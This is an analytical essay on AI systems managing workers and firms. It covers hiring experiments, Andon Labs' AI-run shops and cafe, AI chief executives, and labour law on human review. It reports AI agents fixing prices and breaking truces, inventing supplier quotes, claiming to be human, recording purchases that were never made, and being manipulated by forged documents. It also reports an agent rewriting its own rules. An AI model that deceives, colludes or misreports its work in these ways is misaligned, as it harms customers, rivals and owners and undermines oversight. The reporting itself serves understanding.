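In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel describe a field experiment they ran with a recruitment company and about 70,000 job applicants. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. The direct comparison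 between human and AI interviewers covered 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans. If 100 of every 1,000 applicants received an offer after a human interview, 112 would after an AI interview. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) also reports that 18% more people started work and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* attributes the result to the AI agents being better at detecting the signals that matter for hiring.

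The AI interviews also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of them and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them as human interviews. The extra time may partly explain the good results, because people were still reading the evidence before deciding. It is also what a company would most like to cut, and the experiment did not test what happens when recruiters stop reading carefully or when the AI makes the offer itself. An AI agent has already hired staff for a small shop, but that was a trial with a handful of people.

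*Better Together* (2025) describes two further field experiments, at a recruitment platform, that tested the next stage. Recruiters drew up one shortlist from CVs alone and another with the help of AI interviews. Human interviewers then met candidates from both lists without knowing which list each came from. Candidates from the AI-assisted lists passed between 17.5 and 20 percentage points more often. The standard errors were 8.5 and 11.8 points, so the first result is only just significant at the 5% level and the second is not. The gain was largest for junior candidates, whose CVs contain little. Some applicants dropped out when they had to do an AI interview, and the paper notes that the practice moves the burden of screening from firms to applicants.

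Language models can also advise workers directly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents after their company gave some of them a model that suggested replies during chats. Those with the model resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained most. The agents could ignore any suggestion, so in Kellogg and colleagues' terms the model recommended but did not restrict.

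Workers can use AI without being managed by it, and their use of it is growing quickly. In AIM-WORK, 30% of EU workers had used AI tools for work in the previous year, most often chatbots for writing and translation. These workers were subject to no more algorithmic management than colleagues who used computers and phones without AI. People who used only a mobile device at work, such as drivers and couriers, were subject to the most algorithmic management, so much of the software that managed Europeans as of early 2025 was probably not very sophisticated.

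### Which decisions managers can still check

None of the three surveys measured how often managers override the software, so the usual degree of delegation must partly be inferred. For ordinary employees, the software's decision is most likely a default that a human can change. The software most often decides rosters and tasks, and these decisions are few enough for a person to check. A manager with 40 staff who each work five shifts a week has 200 shifts to look at, and the staff will complain about the worst ones.

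The wage budget also limits her power over the roster. She can easily swap two packers, but adding a sixth to the five the software allowed would exceed the budget, which head office calculated from the target of 24. She can decide who works on Tuesday but has very little authority over how hard they work. That authority belongs to whoever set the target, who is still normally a person. The spread of scheduling software has therefore moved power from local managers towards head offices rather than to AI.

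Platforms have gone further by letting software make decisions that no manager could review, such as job offers that expire in 15 seconds and fares calculated separately for every trip. A driver can decline a job, but doing so may lower his acceptance rate without changing the software's rules. People at Uber still chose to introduce dynamic pricing, and they can withdraw it. In the best hiring experiments, by contrast, the AI only gave advice.

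Dismissals are different because there are so few of them. The Baltimore warehouse had 300 in about 13 months, fewer than one a day. At that rate, a supervisor could read every file and speak to every worker before a dismissal took effect, even where the law does not require it. A company that lets software dismiss people without this step cannot cite the number of decisions as the reason, as a delivery company with 10,000 dispatches a day can.

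## Whether an AI system can run a whole firm

Software that fills rosters or dispatches couriers works inside a firm that people run. For the second link in the chain to hold, AI systems would also have to decide what the firm sells, what it charges, whom it hires and when to change course. Several companies have tried this since 2025, first in simulations and then in real shops. Most of the trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up paid by AI laboratories to test their models.

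### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs published a test called Vending-Bench in February 2025. An AI agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, pays $2 a day for the site, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. These tasks are easy to do for a day, and the test measures whether a model can keep doing them for months without losing track of its orders. The best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned more on average than the one person who tried the same task. But some runs collapsed after the agent misread a delivery date, and in one of them it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

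Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version in which suppliers may cheat, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in early 2026. The Japanese aggregator TechFeed reported that by July Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, about 40% more. Andon Labs, which designed the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, so Opus 5's score is less than a fifth of that. A person new to the game would probably earn less than the estimate.

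### Project Vend and the newsroom

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, opened a small real shop called Project Vend in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An AI agent nicknamed Claudius, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the messaging service Slack, while people from Andon filled the shelves. In about a month the shop's assets fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

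Anthropic says that employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Claudius also passed up a profitable sale when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, replying that it would keep the request in mind.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The two companies gave it better records of customers and stock, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. The companies also gave it a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Seymour cut the number of discounts, but approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The required checks helped much more than the chief executive did, probably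 in part because both agents ran on the same kind of model and were similarly eager to please. A firm that appoints one AI system to supervise another may therefore get less oversight than it expects.

In late 2025 Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal put a similar machine in the paper's newsroom. Reporters there set out to break it, whereas Anthropic's employees had teased the original shop. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, the agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80. Within days the reporters had persuaded it to cut every price to zero. It bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, gave them all away, and finished more than $1,000 in the red.

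A later version in the newsroom had an AI chief executive, which put the prices back up. A reporter then produced forged documents in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's powers, and the shop started giving things away again. She had no formal authority over the business but gained power over it by controlling what the agents believed. Forged documents can fool a human manager too, but a human manager could phone a director to check.

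Andon's agents may have become harder to fool since then. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a letter that one of them had forged on the hotel's letterhead. It had more trouble with volume: when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. This is relevant to running a whole firm, because a large company has to handle many tasks at once.

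### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. According to *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in Accounting Today, Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run the business. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and a cheaper Google model for speech, PYMNTS reports. It chose the stock, set the prices, and interviewed and hired the staff. To buy something, customers pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they want.

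The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article about a visit in the first weeks, describes empty front windows, no price tags and many candles. The shop had already lost about $13,000 by then, according to Bloomberg, and Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to cover its monthly expenses. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

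The founders were right. After about five months the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, about $130 a day, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs had to pay Anthropic about the same amount for the AI, and a little over $60,000 of the original money was left. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was "down $62,000", but that is probably the money remaining, not the money lost.

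Even $40,000 is probably too low an estimate of the loss. If the shop started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and has $60,000 left, it has spent about $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. Andon Market lists 56 opening hours a week on its website, and one clerk at $24 an hour for those hours would cost about $29,600 over 22 weeks. Together these come to about $67,000, not counting stock, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs outside Luna's budget.

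The trial had no comparison shop with a human manager and the same rent, so we can't tell how much of the loss is Luna's fault. Many human shopkeepers also fail in expensive districts. But some of the mistakes are clearly Luna's, such as charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, the local reporter Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. If he is right, the losses are an advertising expense, and Andon can keep the shop open long after an ordinary owner would have closed it. The shop was still open in September, when an SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers.

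### A café in Stockholm

Andon's café in Stockholm, which opened in spring 2026, is harder to run because food spoils. Its agent, Mona, handled the electricity contract, the food registration and the permits competently, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026), but was much worse at ordering. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put these purchases, along with 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

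Andon's staff told HK01 that one cause was the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. When earlier orders dropped out of the window, Mona ordered the same things again. A larger window or a proper stock ledger would fix much of this, and the checklists used in Project Vend had a similar effect.

HK01 reported that the starting budget of more than $21,000 had fallen below $5,000. According to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), by August Mona had spent about $38,000 and taken in about $9,000 while running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Andon then switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The loss of about $29,000 exceeded the starting budget, so Andon had apparently added money.

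The café still did not make a profit after the change of model. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI's usage charges matched or exceeded the café's revenue. The underlying problem is that customers don't come back. The charges would matter little in a busy café, because much of the agent's work, such as ordering and planning shifts, costs about the same for ten customers as for two hundred.

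Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona, a café's AI manager, stopped ordering fresh food during the summer because unsold pastries were being thrown away. The only thing left to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball. Suppose a café buys ten pastries a day at 15 kronor each and sells six at 40. It takes in 240 kronor, pays 150 and makes 90, even though it throws away four pastries. If it buys none, it wastes nothing but loses the 90 kronor, along with customers who would have bought a coffee with a pastry. According to a barista, groups of office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. They could complain to Mona on a wall telephone, but it only repeated the opening hours.

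### Who was running the shops

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told Fortune in June 2026 that AI agents were running real businesses without a human decision-maker. He said of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He estimated that AI could replace the people who run a company like Walmart in about two years and those in health care in about five. He also said the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

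Reporters and employees say that people make or correct many of the decisions in these shops. When Luna left the shop unstaffed for a busy weekend, it changed its plan only after talking to the team, and Andon's staff had to work out how to pay people whose shifts it had cancelled. Entrepreneur, citing a New York Times report, says Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that forced the shop to close. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one employee said. etailment reports that Andon stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for it themselves.

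Luna was a lenient and careless boss. It excused 27 late arrivals without a warning. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and often messaged staff late at night. When a security camera showed a worker using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna wrote stricter rules on phone use, which Petersson called "dystopian". Luna did not tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked.

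SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (April 2026) reported that Luna paid its female staff less than a male colleague. A likely explanation is that he bargained. Bloomberg reports that Luna offered the store lead, Felix Johnson, $21 an hour and he negotiated it up to $24. An agent that gives in to whoever pushes hardest can create a pay gap without any rule about sex, much as Claudius gave discounts to customers who asked most persistently.

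The dismissal of an employee in August shows most clearly that Andon's staff had the final say. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. According to Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*, Andon's staff asked Luna to find the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. On the scale of delegation, Luna's role was advisory, although the headlines described an AI firing someone.

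The AI in Andon's shops is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. It can't see that a family has just walked out, and Luna repeatedly asked a clerk to remove a "coaster" from the floor that is actually a built-in electrical cover. The clerk ignores some of its instructions because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by Slashdot, he said he felt almost as if he ran the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Better cameras and memory would give the AI more of the clerk's information, so the balance of control between them may change.

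By late summer Petersson was more cautious. According to Entrepreneur, he told the New York Times that the experiment proved businesses should not give AI full control. In September, though, Andon announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, phones and banking. It is a research preview with a waiting list. If many people used it, their businesses would give much better evidence than two struggling shops.

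### AI chief executives

Some companies have given an AI the title of chief executive but little power to make decisions. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, announced in 2022 that a virtual executive called Tang Yu would be rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. It described Tang Yu partly as a data hub and analytical tool to support decisions, and human executives continued to run the listed parent company. Dictador, a rum company, gave a similar title to a humanoid robot called Mika. In many countries, company law would not allow such a system to be a director.

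We can judge an AI system's authority better by which of its decisions take effect without a person's approval than by its title. We would want to know how much it can spend, whether it can overrule a human manager, and what has happened when the owner disagreed with it. Claudius, with no title and a limit of $80 per order, probably had more authority over its shop than Tang Yu had over NetDragon.

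Skyfall AI is a start-up from the founders of Maluuba, a research company that Microsoft bought in 2017. As of July 2026, it planned to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and have an AI double its revenue in six months, according to Gil's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026). People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

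In November Skyfall AI introduced the system, called Steve, as "the world's first AI CEO". The company says in the same press release that a human owner still sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions. Before Steve acts, a program called a policy engine checks the action against a set of rules. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for example, let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and hold larger ones. This is a sensible design, and it makes Steve closer to a general manager with a spending limit than to a CEO.

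The owner's control depends on who writes the rules. According to the release, the engine uses rules "that were learnt over time" as well as the owner's. Steve also rewrites its code and instructions, though Skyfall says these changes must stay within the owner's limits. Suppose Steve learns from forty approved refunds of $50 that refunds of that size need no approval. The owner might welcome the saved time, or might not notice that her limit had changed. She could find out from Skyfall's planned public dashboards if they show changes to the rules as well as sales.

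Skyfall reports that monthly revenue at one of its businesses grew 2.3-fold over the last quarter, that revenue at a second stopped falling after five years of decline, and that the third had joined only a week earlier. Skyfall does not name the businesses, and its figures cover revenue but not profit. It had been running the first two on Steve for "over two months", which may be less than the full quarter, so some of the growth could have come before Steve.

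In one of Skyfall's examples, the agents responsible for growth and engineering kept handing a job back to each other during a website update, and one of them lacked the access to do it. Steve responded by having a coordinating agent settle such disputes. An AI-run firm still has to organise its own work, and it may do so by giving one part authority over the others, as human firms do.

In a late 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He thought AI might be good at most of the decisions fairly soon, but that society could take much longer to become comfortable with an AI in charge, because people trust other people more. In the meantime, a company might do the reverse of appointing Tang Yu and keep a human chief executive to reassure investors and staff while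 an AI made nearly all the decisions, without ever announcing that it was run by AI.

### Delegation inside AI laboratories

If a large company comes to hand most of its work to AI, an AI laboratory is a likely place for it to happen first. Laboratories have the most capable models before anyone else and employ the people who know best how to use them. Their research also involves little of the practical work that Andon's agents struggle with, such as dealing with eggs, deliveries and coffee machines.

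In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The label covers work that Claude does under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may overrate the contribution of another copy of itself. Anthropic also sells Claude, so a high figure helps to advertise it. The rise is more informative than the exact level, since a constant bias in the ratings would inflate the figures for both months.

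An AI's share of the work can also differ from its share of the authority. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects and an AI leads 26 of them, while five people choose the projects, divide up the computer chips and decide which results go into the next model. Those five would have most of the authority over research even if the AI led 90 projects. But they would lose it if they relied on the AI to judge which projects were promising and whether the results were sound, because they could then do little but approve its proposals.

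OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. It stressed that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security, a security news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Human control would depend on whether supervisors could still check the system's work, as an intern's supervisor normally can.

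Delegation at a laboratory also affects the firms that rent its models. If an AI system makes some of the laboratory's training choices, it adds another layer to Park's "stacked delegation". A delivery company that objected to how its software handled dismissals might be asking the laboratory to change a value that no person there had chosen. A flaw in the model that does the research could also pass into its successor, then into the software of every firm that rents that successor.

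These figures cover only research. As far as either company has disclosed, people still raise the money, buy the chips, deal with governments and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore far from being AI-run firms, but they are the companies where the share of decisions delegated to AI could rise fastest.

### Would an AI manager do what its owner wants?

Luna was told to make a profit but was too kind to do so. More recent models have had the opposite fault in Andon's simulations. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in charge of competing vending machines. In July 2026, Andon ran it with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) explains that the agents could email each other under pseudonyms.

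The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). If the three machines shared 300 customers equally at $2.15, each would sell 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and make $65. If all the customers switched to the machine charging $2.14, it would sell 300 bottles and make $192. Giving up one cent a bottle would almost triple its profit, so an agent instructed only to maximise its balance has a strong incentive to agree to the deal and then break it.

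Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. At one point it noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later proposed similar arrangements. Opus 5 also offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they followed its retail prices, according to TechFeed. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

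Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be true, because a model that answers honestly in a short test may still lie to a supplier after months of trying to raise its bank balance. A model might also recognise a simulation and treat lying as acceptable, as it is in poker. Petersson replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business. Nobody has reported a cartel in Andon's real shops, but Luna and Mona have used other models and have not been good at maximising anything.

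Honesty seems to have reduced profits in these tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than its predecessors, and that Andon found no deceptive negotiation or attempts to gain power over rivals, but the model also earned less. Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more money. An owner choosing between two systems might see only the difference in profit, and the market would then favour the ruthless one for the same reason it favoured the delivery company that dropped its reviews. One comparison between versions does not show that this trade-off is permanent, and developers could weaken it by training models that are both honest and good at business.

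Whether such a system defies its owner by fixing prices depends on what the owner wants. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and an owner who could go to prison for it would not want her software to arrange a cartel. Another owner might welcome the profits as long as she didn't know how they were made. The US Justice Department has already accused a maker of commercial pricing software of helping landlords coordinate rents.

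An experiment in *Nature* suggests that many people would belong to the second group. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report the result of a die roll, and paid them more for higher numbers. When people reported the results themselves, about 95% were honest. When they let a program report for them and had to write its rules explicitly, about three-quarters stayed honest. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, at most about 16% did.

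The researchers also had participants write instructions to either a human agent or a language model. The language models carried out fully dishonest instructions more often than the humans did. A ban on the specific form of cheating was the most effective safeguard, and general reminders about ethics did much less. The participants were online volunteers earning small bonuses, and the models are now several generations old, so the exact rates may not carry over to a company. Still, the result gives less reason to hope that an AI workforce would restrain a dishonest executive better than employees do, at least where the developer has not trained the model to refuse that particular order.

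Together, Andon's simulations and this experiment suggest how an AI-run firm could break the law without its owner ordering it to. The owner gives the system a legitimate instruction to maximise profit, and the system finds that deceit increases profit. It may conclude that it is doing what she asked. She could still switch it off at any time, but while the firm is profitable she may see no reason to check what it is doing.

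## Whether the law keeps a human in charge

The law can require an owner to check a profitable AI system even if she sees no reason to. Some laws give workers a right to have a person make or review the decisions that affect them most, and lawmakers in Europe and California have recently strengthened such rights. Company law also limits who can be a director, but Argentina's government has proposed a type of company that would need hardly any people.

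### What the reviewer must do

| Law | Whom it protects | What a human must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone facing a significant decision made solely by software | Step in when the person asks, and hear her side | Since May 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through apps and websites | Take every decision to suspend or remove a worker, and review other decisions on request | From 2 December 2026, where states have passed the necessary laws |
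| EU AI Act | Workers whom high-risk AI systems assess or direct | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it | From 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Employees, but not contractors | Corroborate the software's output before the employer relies mainly on it to discipline or dismiss someone | From 1 July 2027 |

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes "solely", so a company could argue that the restriction did not apply because an employee had clicked a button.

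The Amsterdam Court of Appeal closed much of this gap in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against Uber and the Indian ride company Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software flagged suspicious patterns and that employees in Kraków then reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges rejected it because Uber had not shown what those employees were qualified to judge, and the drivers had had no chance to explain themselves. They found that the human involvement was little more than "a purely symbolic act". In Ola's case, they objected to software that scored drivers on their probability of fraud and cut their pay. They ordered both companies to tell drivers more about how the systems worked.

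In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about credit scores that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, software that officially only advises a manager may be making the decision if she nearly always follows its recommendations.

Enforcement has been slow. In 2020 a French human rights group complained to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to the regulator's notice, *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch regulator took over the case because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam, and in August 2026 it fined the company €825 million. According to NDTV Profit's *Uber Faces $966-Million Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated Systems*, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking long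 detours to raise the fare. Drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently.

Rijo (2026) writes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that no human reviewed the deactivations. Uber disputes the decision and says that people reviewed the permanent ones. It will appeal and says it now uses human review and lets drivers contest suspensions, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. The drivers have waited six years for a decision that a court could still overturn.

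### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, leaves much less room for a symbolic reviewer. Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. That protection matters because reviewers who fear that their boss is counting their overrides will make fewer of them.

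Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of automated decisions. If the platform suspends someone, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation.

The ban on automated suspension means a platform needs staff on duty at all hours. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has assaulted her, the platform cannot rely on software alone to lock his account. A large company can easily afford the staff, but a small one may find it hard.

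Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that only three of the 27, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, had done so by then. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The delay matters because a directive binds governments but does not directly bind private companies. A courier in Berlin generally can't sue a platform under Article 10 until Germany passes a law, although she can still use the GDPR, which applies directly.

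The European Commission can take late governments to court, but the likely penalties are small. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million, about 40 cents per resident, for its delay with a separate directive on whistle-blowers. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), some governments may also be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive they have yet to put into national law, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

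The directive covers only platform work, but the EU AI Act will also apply to ordinary workplaces, because it treats most AI systems used to recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk. An employer that uses one will have to assign people with the necessary competence and authority to oversee it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The system's design must also help them notice when they are trusting it too much.

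These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them for workplace systems until December 2027. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A warehouse that buys scheduling software in 2026 could therefore use it for years without the duties applying.

### California's ban on robot bosses

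California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill of the same name in 2025. That bill would have covered contractors as well as employees, and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and job assignments, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new law covers only discipline and dismissal, not rosters or workloads, and it excludes most ride drivers.

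If an employer relies "primarily" on software to discipline or dismiss someone, a human must first corroborate the software's output. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employee receives a written notice that software was the main basis for the decision and that a person corroborated the output, and can ask for a description of the data about them.

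TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that reviewers must supply their own evidence. The National Law Review's summary suggests a weaker rule, under which the information behind the output may be enough. Software might recommend a warning for the warehouse packer whose recorded rate fell to 20 orders an hour because she spent ten minutes looking for tape. A reviewer could corroborate that output by checking the scans, without learning about the tape. If he asked her, he might withdraw the warning. Much will depend on whether courts read "incomplete" to include what the scanner could not record.

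An employer could also claim that it did not rely primarily on the software. If a manager weighs a software score along with a brief conversation and a glance at the file, the employee will have difficulty proving which mattered most.

### Does review change the outcome?

Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of that group said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. This suggests that review can change outcomes and that the software was often wrong. But the figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The workers were also cleared only after losing their accounts and, in some cases, probably income they needed for rent.

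Other research is less encouraging about reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to faulty software. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations followed discriminatory recommendations about as often as fair ones.

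These findings are compatible if the result depends on what the reviewer knows. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and 480 of them are innocent, roughly the proportion in Texas. One reviewer sees only the trip records that triggered the flag, which look suspicious by definition, and clears a tenth of the innocent drivers. The company wrongly dismisses the other 432. Another reviewer phones each driver, hears about road closures and faulty satellite navigation, and clears four-fifths of the innocent drivers, so the company wrongly dismisses 96. If each call and check takes 20 minutes, the second method takes about 333 hours, or two months of one person's work.

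A platform with plenty of drivers may not think careful human review is worth paying for, since it loses little when it wrongly dismisses one of them. The law can therefore improve outcomes by specifying what the reviewer must do, as well as requiring that there be one. For example, the Amsterdam judges objected that drivers had no chance to be heard, and the law could require the reviewer to hear from the driver.

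Software can also push people out without dismissing them. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders by reducing their access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. If a courier receives 30 jobs a week and the software offers him 4% fewer each week, he will get about 18 a week after twelve weeks. No single week's cut would look like a dismissal that needs a human decision. The directive's phrase about decisions that do equal harm might cover the total reduction, but national courts will have to decide.

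### A company with nobody in it

Rules about human reviewers assume that a company has people who could do the reviewing. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that buys back its own shares until it owns itself, then replaces its workers and managers with machines. It remains the same legal person on paper, so it still owns its factory, owes its debts and can sue its customers. Dan-Cohen used the example to argue that a company cannot be merely a convenient name for the people in it, since it could in principle outlast all of them.

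Company law makes this hard. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a corporation may not vote shares it owns in itself. If it owned every share, nobody could elect the directors.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, found what he thought was an easier route through the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible type of company that American states offer. An LLC has members instead of shareholders and runs largely according to a contract called an operating agreement. Bayern's method, which he set out in articles from 2014 onwards, has five steps:

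1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement for it.
3. The agreement provides that the LLC will act as a certain program's output directs.
4. She transfers money or other property to the LLC.
5. She withdraws and leaves the LLC without any members.

The result is a zero-member company, a legal person controlled by a program that is not itself a legal person. If the program rents a warehouse, the lease binds the LLC, and the founder no longer has any right to stop it.

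The last step is the weak point because, under the model statute on which many states base their laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule, since the statute doesn't list it among the rules that members can't change. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, disputed that reading. A judge might well conclude that legislators wrote the 90-day rule to wind up abandoned companies, not to let companies exist indefinitely without members. In a variant, two LLCs become members of each other, so that neither ever lacks a member. No court appears to have tested either method.

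In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, also an American law professor, argued that people did not need Bayern's trick because they could put an algorithm in control of most types of company. He expected such companies to be especially useful to criminals, because the police would have nobody to arrest. He also doubted that any one state could prevent them. American states compete for the fees that companies pay to incorporate, and they generally recognise companies from other states. If Delaware banned algorithm-controlled companies, their founders could incorporate elsewhere and still do business in Delaware.

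American registries seldom record who really controls a company. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most companies to report this to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. An official could therefore look up an LLC without learning whether a person or a program makes its decisions.

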